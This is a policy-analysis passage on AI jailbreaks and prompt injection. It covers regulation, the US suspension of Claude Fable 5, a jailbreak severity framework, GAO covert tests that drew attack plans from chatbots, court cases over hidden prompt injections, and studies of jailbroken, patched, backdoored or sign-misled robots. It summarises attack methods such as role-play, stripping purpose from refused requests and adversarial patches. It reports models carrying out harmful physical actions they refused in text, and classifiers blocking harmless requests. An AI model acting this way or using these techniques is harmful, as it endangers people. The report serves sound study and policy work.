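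Universal jailbreaks, the most serious kind, work consistently across many types of harmful requests. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports one in GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 flagship model from OpenAI. It also cites research that combined simple, publicly available techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

As with prompt injection, success rates vary with the testers' effort, so the cost of a jailbreak may be a more useful measure. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI launched a ranking of models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions, using requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A regulator could compare the cost of jailbreaking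 a model with what a criminal can afford.

### What the rules require

The first US rule was President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their red-team tests. The order covered models even if their developers had added safeguards against misuse, so a company couldn't avoid reporting by pointing to its chatbot's refusals. But it did not require any particular level of resistance to jailbreaks. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it.

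Article 55 of the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act's articles don't mention jailbreaks, but a recital lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the dangers to consider.

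The EU's Code of Practice for these models, published on 10 July 2025, is more specific. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter commit to safeguards that can withstand adversarial pressure, and the Code gives jailbreaking as an example. It doesn't set a maximum success rate for attacks or a minimum cost for carrying them out. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers. It can test a model itself, order the developer to withdraw it, or fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

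China has set a numerical target for refusals. Its standards committee on cybersecurity issued security requirements for generative AI services in February 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect on 1 November 2025. Providers must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those in a test. Providers must also monitor inputs for attacks, but the requirements include no separate target for questions disguised by a jailbreak. A model could therefore pass the refusal test and still answer the same questions when a user presents them as role-play. The standard is formally voluntary, but Chinese authorities use its requirements when deciding whether a service may open to the public.

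California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow what they have published, and report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer would have to report the harm if a jailbreak contributed to a catastrophe, but a successful jailbreak is not in itself a reportable incident.

The table counts from 31 December 2022, the last day of the month in which role-play prompts spread, so each figure is a minimum.

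| Event | Date | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' automated attack | 27 July 2023 | 208 |
| US executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | 303 |
| NIST's first finished taxonomy, which describes jailbreaks | 4 January 2024 | 369 |
| China's first security requirements | 29 February 2024 | 425 |
| AI Act signed | 13 June 2024 | 530 |
| Revocation of the US order | 20 January 2025 | 751 |
| EU Code of Practice | 10 July 2025 | 922 |
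| AI Act's testing duty applies | 2 August 2025 | 945 |
| SB 53 signed | 29 September 2025 | 1,003 |
| SB 53 applies | 1 January 2026 | 1,097 |
| US order against Fable 5 | 12 June 2026 | 1,259 |
| Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties on these models | 2 August 2026 | 1,310 |
| US government's covert tests made public | 18 November 2026 | 1,418 |

These rules all deal with developers, apart from suits against people who sell jailbreaks. None of the rules states how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should take a model off the market, which US officials had to decide in June 2026.

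### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that also blocked many harmless requests about computer security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

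Xander Davies, who leads the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote that his colleagues had got harmful answers to single questions within a few hours of getting access to the model (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). After two more days, their jailbreak sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a harmful task with tools. Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak.

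The US government acted after Amazon reported that its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, cites reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. At 5:21 pm the next day, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to keep Fable 5 and Mythos from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

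The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Officials also told *Politico* that they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate.

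The Commerce Department could move so quickly because it used an "is informed" letter under the export control rules, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review identified the order as this type of letter after Bloomberg published the text. Lawfare explains that the licence requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. But Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

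HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a section of the export rules on foreign military intelligence. Neither was written with jailbreaks in mind. The *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that it is also unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreign user's prompt.

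Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was too narrow to justify the order. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also says that the capabilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge.

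The best argument for the order was that Fable 5 contained an unusually capable model. An official told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same risk, so even a small gap in the safeguards might have justified caution while experts checked how far it went. Semafor also reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak, though the basis for the suspicion was unclear and Anthropic said officials had never raised it. But if Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique did not give access to the capabilities that made the model dangerous.

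Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Much like Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak, the new classifier addressed one known way around the safeguards but did not fix the general weakness.

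The order came one day after Jassy's warning. Even the Jeep recall took longer to follow the *Wired* article. But NHTSA had a recall law designed for dangerous products and a manufacturer with a repair ready, whereas the Commerce Department had a power designed for exports and no published test of how severe a jailbreak had to be to justify an order. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so under a transparent law with clear criteria.

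### Four scores for a jailbreak

Anthropic published a draft severity scale after Fable 5 returned. In November, the Frontier Model Forum issued version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which is very similar to Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* compares the Forum's framework with CVSS, the system security teams use to rate software flaws. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* had earlier proposed a numerical score for jailbreaks, also based on CVSS. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on its framework before then.

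The framework gives a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3.

| Score | What earns a 0 | What earns a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing tools and models offer | Roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | It works for one action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
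| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they produce a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rest.

Two invented jailbreaks show why. The first is a paragraph, posted on a public forum, that lets any novice get a chatbot to write simple password-guessing programs and crude spyware, both of which are already free to download. It scores 0 for capability gain and 3 for everything else. The second took specialists months and privileged access to find. It gets the model to break into one brand of electronic hotel lock, which no other tool can open, and an expert has to guide it throughout. It scores 3 for capability gain and 0 for everything else.

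Adding up the scores would give the forum paragraph 9 points and the hotel-lock jailbreak only 3. The developer's emergency team would then work on the paragraph first, even though criminals could get everything it offers elsewhere. Capability gain instead sets the minimum and maximum rating, so the paragraph's high scores cannot make it a grave threat, and the other jailbreak's low scores cannot make it trivial. The Forum still expects developers to handle problems rated 0 through their usual policies and security ratings.

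A jailbreak's capability gain can also change even if the jailbreak doesn't. Anthropic illustrates this in its draft with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today it would score 0, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

A moving baseline helps a security team set priorities, but it is awkward for public policy because the ratings can fall even as the danger to the public rises. If one company released a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models would score lower, since attackers could use that model instead.

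Anthropic's draft also limits its top score for capability gain to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts. A jailbreak that made thousands of novices moderately competent might score lower, even if it led to more crime.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would have scored 0 for capability gain. An agreed scale might have given officials a reason to wait, if they trusted whoever did the scoring. A developer has an incentive to give jailbreaks of its own product low ratings, so a government would need its own testers to check them. Both drafts also allow for human judgement. Anthropic's lets reviewers raise a rating above the calculated level, for instance when no quick fix exists, but never lower it.

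The Forum's framework covers only cyberattacks, so it doesn't rate a jailbreak that yields instructions for a bomb or makes a robot injure someone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that every member company's safety framework names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, which may explain why the Forum started with them. Scoring single jailbreaks may also miss a harmful task split across several models.

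### The covert tests

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, tried to get ordinary chatbots to produce attack plans. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the agency to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. The results became public on 18 November in GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

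The investigators chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because they were widely used, and did not tell the developers. MeriTalk reports that they randomly assigned two platforms to a mass-casualty attack with an explosive and two to an attack on the electrical grid. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Flash and models from the GPT-5 series. All four platforms put up some resistance, but the investigators got past it with familiar techniques, including role-play and gradual sequences of requests, and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours.

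GAO withheld its prompts and did not reveal which platform produced which plan. It checked the plans by doing research, visiting sites and consulting experts, and judged them "largely viable". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports some errors, including inaccurate maps and an attack date when the expected event was not taking place. GAO did not test every instruction, and its investigators added information from outside sources and their own experience.

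The safeguards stopped many requests, though an attacker needs only a few useful answers. Kevin Walsh of GAO described a discussion with one company about more than 300 prompts. The company's representatives said about a third had produced harmless answers, a third refusals and a third safer alternatives. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh said, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

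Some safeguards took effect too late to stop an attacker from copying the answers. One company suspended an investigator's account after the test had ended. Two others removed parts of the chats, though GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

All four companies replied that they had improved their products since the tests. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. GAO did not verify this. OpenAI also objected that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said that the paid US accounts GAO used were lower-risk than free or foreign ones. That may be a sensible way to direct moderation, but a domestic attacker could also pay for an account.

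Anthropic raised the most substantial objection, pointing out that GAO had no comparison group using only a search engine, so the tests could not show how much the chatbots helped. Capability gain in the Forum's framework addresses the same question. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any advantage in speed was outside its remit.

GAO also agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for a comparison between platforms. If each platform's safeguards had only a 50% chance of failing in a test like this, all four would still fail one time in 16. The tests therefore don't reliably measure how often such attempts succeed. They are still good evidence that determined people could get past the safeguards on popular products in 2026, because one success is enough to show that.

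Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy, transparency issues in commercial generative AI development* describes an assessment, completed in October 2024, in which GAO had already warned Congress that malicious users constantly looked for ways around safeguards. Two years later the agency demonstrated the danger itself, but it made no recommendations because it had reviewed private products rather than a government programme. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, promised an early hearing and said she would look into requiring more rigorous safety tests.

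Such a requirement could build on GAO's method. Several teams could attempt the same tasks on every model, while a comparison group used only a search engine. Repeating the tests after major updates would also let the government check claims such as OpenAI's, which are currently based on the company's own replay.

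## Courts: when deceiving a model is unlawful

Unlike GAO's investigators, who worked for a federal agency at a senator's request, a private person who bypasses a commercial chatbot's safeguards has no official backing, and the company may sue or ask prosecutors to act. In the United States, it would probably rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, which allows both prosecutions and private suits.

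The Act was written for people who access computers without permission. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) asked whether it also covers people who deceive a system without accessing it. Three of them had worked on the stop-sign stickers. A car's camera takes in whatever is beside the road, so a person with stickers can change what it sees without breaking into the car's computer.

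Courts reached different conclusions in earlier cases. In *United States v. Kane*, a gambler discovered that pressing an electronic poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it register him as the winner. The court agreed that the machine was a protected computer but refused to apply the Act because he had not bypassed any security measure. In *United States v. Mitra*, however, a court applied the Act to a man who had jammed a police radio system with his own signal. Calo and colleagues noted that courts tend to read the law more broadly when public safety is at stake.

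A broad reading of the Act could apply to people few would call hackers. If a court convicted someone of defacing a stop sign so that a driverless car misreads it, it could also convict a traveller whose make-up stops an airport camera from recognising her. She has done much the same thing to a government computer, and for some government computers the Act does not require the usual proof of harm. Calo and colleagues thought most people would see the make-up as a reasonable way to protect privacy, but they could not find a clear line in the Act between the two cases.

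### What the Supreme Court narrowed

Two offences in the Act are most relevant to deceiving a model. The first is obtaining information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. The second is knowingly transmitting a "program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causing damage without authorisation. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

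In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) considered whether eight kinds of attack would amount to either offence. They imagined an attacker who is a legitimate customer of an image-recognition service and has accepted its terms of use. At the time, four federal appeals courts held that using a computer for an improper purpose, such as one its terms forbid, could exceed authorised access. Three others held that a user exceeded authorised access only by getting past a technical barrier.

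The Supreme Court settled most of that dispute on 3 June 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had searched a police database in exchange for money. The Court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database and his reasons did not matter. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can. The ruling did not change the damage offence.

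### A sticker, an email and a web page

A sticker on a stop sign fits neither offence well. Whoever puts it there obtains no information from the car. Calo and colleagues saw arguments both for and against treating it as the damage offence. The sign arguably transmits "information" to the car, but they thought it a stretch to treat a change in the car's surroundings like malicious code. Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded that feeding a model a misleading input is unlikely to count as damage, since it corrupts no files and leaves the system working.

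This gap matters less because other laws already protect road signs. In England and Wales, for example, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to interfere with a traffic sign in an obviously dangerous way, regardless of whether a person or a model misreads it.

The case for liability is stronger when a hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant forward its owner's bank statements to the sender. Anyone may send the owner an email, but the sender had no permission to read the owner's files. In *Van Buren*'s terms, the gate to those files was down for him. His lawyer would reply that he never entered the computer and that the assistant used permissions its owner had given it. But it would be strange if tricking the assistant into sending the statements made the theft lawful.

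If the email instead made the assistant delete the statements, the damage offence would fit well, because the sender would have transmitted a command that destroyed data. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that "reprogramming", where an attacker makes a model perform a task its creator did not intend, would probably count as damage too. On that view, forwarding the statements might also count, even though the originals are intact.

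Siva Kumar and colleagues thought poisoning very likely to count as damage, but their example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. In 2016, users taught it to post racist comments by sending messages directly to it. Someone who publishes a poisoned page on his own website sends nothing to a developer until the developer's software collects the page.

A prosecutor would also have to prove that the defendant intended the damage. That may be easy if he published false medical advice to sabotage a chatbot. Intent is less clear for an illustrator who alters the pictures on her own website so that a model trained on them without her permission learns badly. Calo and colleagues imagined a lender that invites the public to rate behaviour, and teenagers who respond by rating thousands of skateboarding pictures as "risk averse". One of the teenagers, whose own page is full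 of such pictures, then gets a loan and defaults. The lender could call this sabotage, but the teenagers could answer, like the poker player, that they had only used the system as it was designed to be used.

### Britain and the EU

European offences also depend on a lack of permission. Calo and colleagues note that the Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, defines illegal access as access to a computer system "without right". A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish such access when the attacker infringes a security measure, and to punish anyone who seriously hinders a system by inputting data without right. Using a poisoned page or a hidden instruction could be an offence of the second kind if it did enough harm.

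Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may fit the email better than the American law. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager bombarded his former employer with emails. The High Court held that a company which accepts email consents to ordinary messages, but not to messages sent to disrupt its system. By the same reasoning, someone with an AI assistant consents to receiving emails, but not to strangers giving the assistant hidden commands. The analogy is imperfect because the emails in *Lennon* were used to impair a system, not to steal from it.

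Britain also has the Fraud Act 2006, which directly covers false representations submitted to a system that responds without human involvement. Someone who sends an insurer's model an altered X-ray to support a false claim could therefore be guilty of fraud, and a court would not need to decide whether he "accessed" anything. The Act is less useful against an instruction such as "forward these files", because a command is not a false statement.

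### The cases so far

| Case | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft v. an alleged network selling access past its safeguards (Virginia, filed 19 December 2024) | Computer fraud, trademark, copyright-protection and racketeering laws, among others | Judge authorised a website seizure by 10 January 2025; no contested ruling appears to have followed |
| OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical (Massachusetts, filed 26 February 2025) | Trade secrets, computer fraud, copyright protection, contract, unfair competition | Withdrawn on 23 October 2025 |
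| OpenEvidence v. Doximity (Massachusetts, filed 20 June 2025) | Computer fraud, contract, unjust enrichment | Judge let these claims proceed by early February 2026 |
| OpenEvidence v. Veracity Health (California, filed June 2025) | Included breach of terms of service | Settlement announced on 31 October 2025 |
| Two lawyers before a Brazilian labour court | Misconduct in litigation | Fine in May 2026 |
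| *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* (Connecticut) | The court's authority over its own proceedings | Loss of electronic filing on 6 August 2026 |

Microsoft brought its case under seal. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records the seizure of a website that Microsoft called instrumental to the scheme. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) reports that Microsoft named developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam on 27 February 2025. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* accuses the group of using its Azure OpenAI Service to make sexual images, including images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft alleged that the group gained access with credentials stolen from customers. Using someone else's credentials is ordinary hacking, so a court could find for Microsoft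 without deciding whether a jailbreak alone is unlawful.

The OpenEvidence cases have the same complication. OpenEvidence sells an AI service that answers medical questions for health professionals. It accused Pathway Medical of typing in "dozens" of prompt injections to make the model reveal how it worked. But Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports that Pathway also allegedly posed as a medical provider in Florida to gain access. Pathway argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that OpenEvidence had not stated a valid claim under the CFAA.

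OpenEvidence withdrew its trade-secrets suit against Pathway after Doximity bought the company. It kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the allegations in its case against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reported that the terms of OpenEvidence's settlement with Veracity were not immediately available.

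That left Doximity, whose executives had allegedly impersonated physicians. Bloomberg Law reports that Judge Richard Stearns let the computer-fraud claim go ahead, along with Doximity's counterclaims for defamation and false advertising. At this stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. The service required a ten-digit professional ID to register, so the alleged impersonation could matter as much as the prompts.

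The two cases about court documents come closer to punishing prompt injection itself. In Brazil, two lawyers hid an instruction telling the court's AI not to challenge their documents. The system flagged the text before the model processed it, and the court fined the lawyers about R$84,000 (US$16,000), according to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*.

In Connecticut, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself, put tiny white text in a motion telling any AI model to agree with it. Judge Walter Spader noticed odd blank spaces while reading the motion on paper. After a warning, Elliott hid more messages. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) reports that Elliott must now file everything in person, on paper. Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, so the hidden instructions could not have influenced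 the judge. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* explains that he held the attempt was enough to justify sanctions.

### People who report flaws

Researchers often have to do what attackers do, and the CFAA has no exception for them. Siva Kumar and colleagues argued that strict terms of use mainly deter researchers, because criminals ignore them. They predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading of the CFAA and that this would improve security, since companies would have to build defences instead of relying on their terms. The Court did choose the narrow reading in *Van Buren*, which removed much of the risk of prosecution for merely breaking a website's rules.

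The damage offence still applies to a researcher who poisons a live system as a test. Under a Justice Department policy from May 2022, federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. They generally need to show a loss of at least $5,000. *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA ‘Loss’ Beyond Technological Harm* describes a federal appeals court ruling that the cost of investigating can count towards that loss. A company that hires consultants to investigate an unwelcome test might therefore reach the threshold through their fees, but it would still have to prove that the access was unauthorised.

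Copyright law adds another risk because it forbids bypassing technical locks on protected works. Security researchers have an exemption, but on 28 October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused a separate one for research into bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI. The refusal left researchers' main obstacles, such as suspended accounts, in place. The reasoning, which may be correct, was that these obstacles came from the companies' control of their platforms and not from the copyright rule.

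A later ruling suggests that the copyright risk may be small for someone who only types prompts. In December 2025, a New York judge found that the publisher Ziff Davis had not shown that written instructions for bots to stay away were a technical barrier, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). A chatbot's written instruction to keep something secret is arguably similar. However, the case was about copying websites, and a court might treat a classifier that blocks answers as a technical barrier.

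In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. AI companies would promise not to sue these researchers or close their accounts. The second promise matters because a researcher without an account cannot test the company's models, even if nobody sues.

Progress since then has been piecemeal. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a report on an expert workshop, had already noted that many organisations reduce the legal risk by authorising outsiders to test their products. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs such programmes, published a safe-harbour statement for AI research that protects researchers only from the customers that adopt it. Portugal went further in December 2025 by exempting good-faith security research from its cybercrime law under strict conditions. The same month, a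 British minister said the government was considering a similar defence.

### Whether courts are faster

Courts can act on a new attack without waiting for a new law, and the fastest cases took only weeks, less time than a legislature needs. A judge authorised the website seizure within 22 days of Microsoft's filing, and Elliott lost his electronic filing rights 13 days after submitting the motion.

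The courts look slower when the delay is counted from the start of each attack. The seizure came 719 to 771 days after role-play jailbreaks spread in December 2022. The Brazilian fine came at least 1,327 days after Willison's post on prompt injection, while NIST had described that attack in a finished taxonomy after 479 days. A court has to wait until somebody has a grievance, can identify the attacker and thinks a lawsuit is worth the cost.

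A case can also end quickly without making the rule clear to anyone else. A withdrawn or settled case sets no precedent, and two of OpenEvidence's three suits ended that way. Spader's decision is a reasoned ruling on prompt injection, but it rests on a judge's power over his own courtroom. A company cannot use that power against someone whose email caused its AI assistant to leak files.

Participants in the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* thought the law was too immature for comprehensive legislation. That was a reasonable argument for letting courts go first, but it weakens each time the parties settle before a judge answers the main question. In the meantime, legislators could clarify the CFAA's limits and exempt research on AI systems' resilience, as Calo and colleagues recommended. Neither of these smaller changes requires a complete theory of when tricking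 a machine is hacking.

They also suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could treat poor resistance to known attacks as an unfair business practice. The agency could then pursue the company that sold the vulnerable product without having to classify the attacker as a hacker. The company is also usually much easier to find than the attacker.

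## Robots controlled by AI models: which rules apply and what they leave out

When someone tricks a robot into injuring a person, the victim will usually find it easier to pursue the company that sold the robot than the person who tricked it. Whether the company had a duty to prevent the trick depends on what the law covers. A rule may cover the machine, its network connection, the model that controls it or the resulting movement.

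### From words to movement

A language model can control a robot as a planner. It receives a request and a list of the robot's commands, such as "walk forward" or "sit", and writes a sequence of them for conventional software to carry out. A vision-language-action model skips the written plan and outputs the movement itself:

a = π(camera images, instruction, joint positions)

a = (Δx, Δy, Δz, Δr₁, Δr₂, Δr₃, g)

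Here π is the model and a is the next movement of the robot's hand. The first three numbers shift the hand, the next three rotate it, and g opens or closes the gripper. OpenVLA, an open model of this kind, divides the range of each movement into 256 steps and picks one for each, much as a chatbot picks the next word.

Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in text. "Move the hand three centimetres to the left" is harmless as text, but the movement could injure someone, depending on what is there. *BadRobot* (2024) adds that models check commands written like program code less strictly than ordinary language. A robot can therefore give a reassuring answer while carrying out an unsafe plan.

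In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) automated the search for jailbreaks that work on robots. One model writes a prompt, and the robot's model responds. A second model scores how harmful the response is, and a third checks whether the robot could carry out the commands in it. The first model uses the scores to improve its prompt, for up to ten rounds.

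The researchers tried seven harmful tasks on each of three systems, five times per task. When they asked directly, the systems complied in 5, 1 and 3 of 35 attempts. With the automated prompts, all three complied every time. Two of the systems were real robots: a wheeled Jackal with a GPT-4o planner, and the Go2, a robot dog that anyone could buy. The third, a driving model called Dolphins, only wrote plans in response to video clips.

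A much simpler method worked almost as well. After a refusal, the researchers asked for the same movement without mentioning its purpose, and the three systems complied in 35, 32 and 34 of 35 attempts. For example, a robot that refuses to block a fire exit may still agree to stand in front of that door. The researchers could also get the Go2 to switch off its obstacle avoidance, so a safety feature offers little protection if the model is allowed to disable it.

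The models in those robots are now old, but newer ones have a similar weakness. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven 2026 models five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of requests when asked for instructions in text, but 19% when controlling a simulated two-armed robot using its camera images.

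The refusal rate was still only 18% when the researchers told the robot's model what the objects were, so having to recognise them for itself does not seem to explain the difference. The researchers then ran 864 trials on a real robot. Six models refused 18% of the trials in which they set the position of the hands, and three of those models refused 41% of the trials in which they set the angles of the joints. GPT-5.6 Sol refused no requests on the real robot, even though it refused every request in text.

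Some models failed because they misidentified an object. Others identified it but did not work out the danger. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on two cleaning products in 21 of 22 trials, yet in 18 of those 21 it tried to mix them, which would have produced a toxic gas. In three trials, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised a doll and stabbed it anyway. The researchers acknowledge that stabbing a doll hurts nobody, but the model had refused to do it whenever they asked in text.

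This study is the strongest evidence from 2026 because it compares the same models on the same tasks and confirms the result on real hardware. But it tested only one wording of each task. It also used almost no deception, so it measures how models respond to plain harmful requests, not to attacks. An attacker who can already give a robot orders may not need a jailbreak.

Robocurve, a robot-safety company where several of these researchers work, also tested models with blurred and edited camera pictures. According to Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026), five models attempted dangerous tasks in 27% of trials with the original pictures, about 88% with blurred ones and 97% with pictures edited to disguise the objects. The 97% figure is the least surprising, because cutting an object looks harmless if the picture shows it as an apple. An attacker would normally need access to the camera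 feed to edit the picture. The result for blurred pictures is more worrying, since a dirty lens could have the same effect without any attacker.

### Patterns and printed signs

Someone who cannot give a robot orders can still put things where its cameras will see them. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, designed a small coloured patch that pushes OpenVLA towards the wrong movement. One version of their method looks for the patch, δ, that will

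minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ(x + δ) − yᵢ*)²

Here x is the camera picture and yᵢ is the movement the model predicts in direction i. The target, yᵢ*, is the allowed movement furthest from the correct one, because neighbouring steps among the 256 are almost identical and a small error would hardly matter.

In simulation, the robot failed 23.5% of its tasks without a patch, 28.3% with a patch of random noise, and up to 100% with the designed patch. In 100 trials on a real robot arm, the attack worked just over 43% of the time.

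Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, put a similar pattern on a ball with a radius of three centimetres. They developed the pattern by changing it and watching how simulated robots reacted, without needing to see inside the models. On a real two-armed robot, the ball cut the average success rate from 60% to 28% for one model, Pi0, and from 43% to 18% for another, RDT.

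The comparison lacks a plain ball, so some of the drop may come from adding any unfamiliar object. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check for its attack, a patch that looks like an ordinary picture. In simulation, an unaltered picture raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%. The altered picture raised it to between 79% and 100%, depending on the training data and on how much the attacker knew about the model. The alteration therefore caused most of the increase, but a safety test should also include harmless clutter.

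A planner can also contain a backdoor. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* describes an experiment at Binghamton University in which a trigger at the end of a request made a real robot go for a plastic hand instead of an apple. Such backdoors mainly threaten companies that buy their planning model from someone else.

Printed instructions require less technical skill. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed one robotic vehicle in front of another, so that the second should stop, and put up a printed sign telling it to proceed. GPT-4o, which controlled the second vehicle, chose to proceed in 88% of cases when the sign was on the vehicle ahead, 93% when it was beside the route, and 4% when there was no sign. One of its answers mentioned a possible collision but still told the vehicle to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

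The researchers used photographs from a real vehicle's camera but scored the model's commands, not collisions. They tested drones only in simulation. Without a sign, the drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris, but a sign reading "Safe to land" diverted it to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs.

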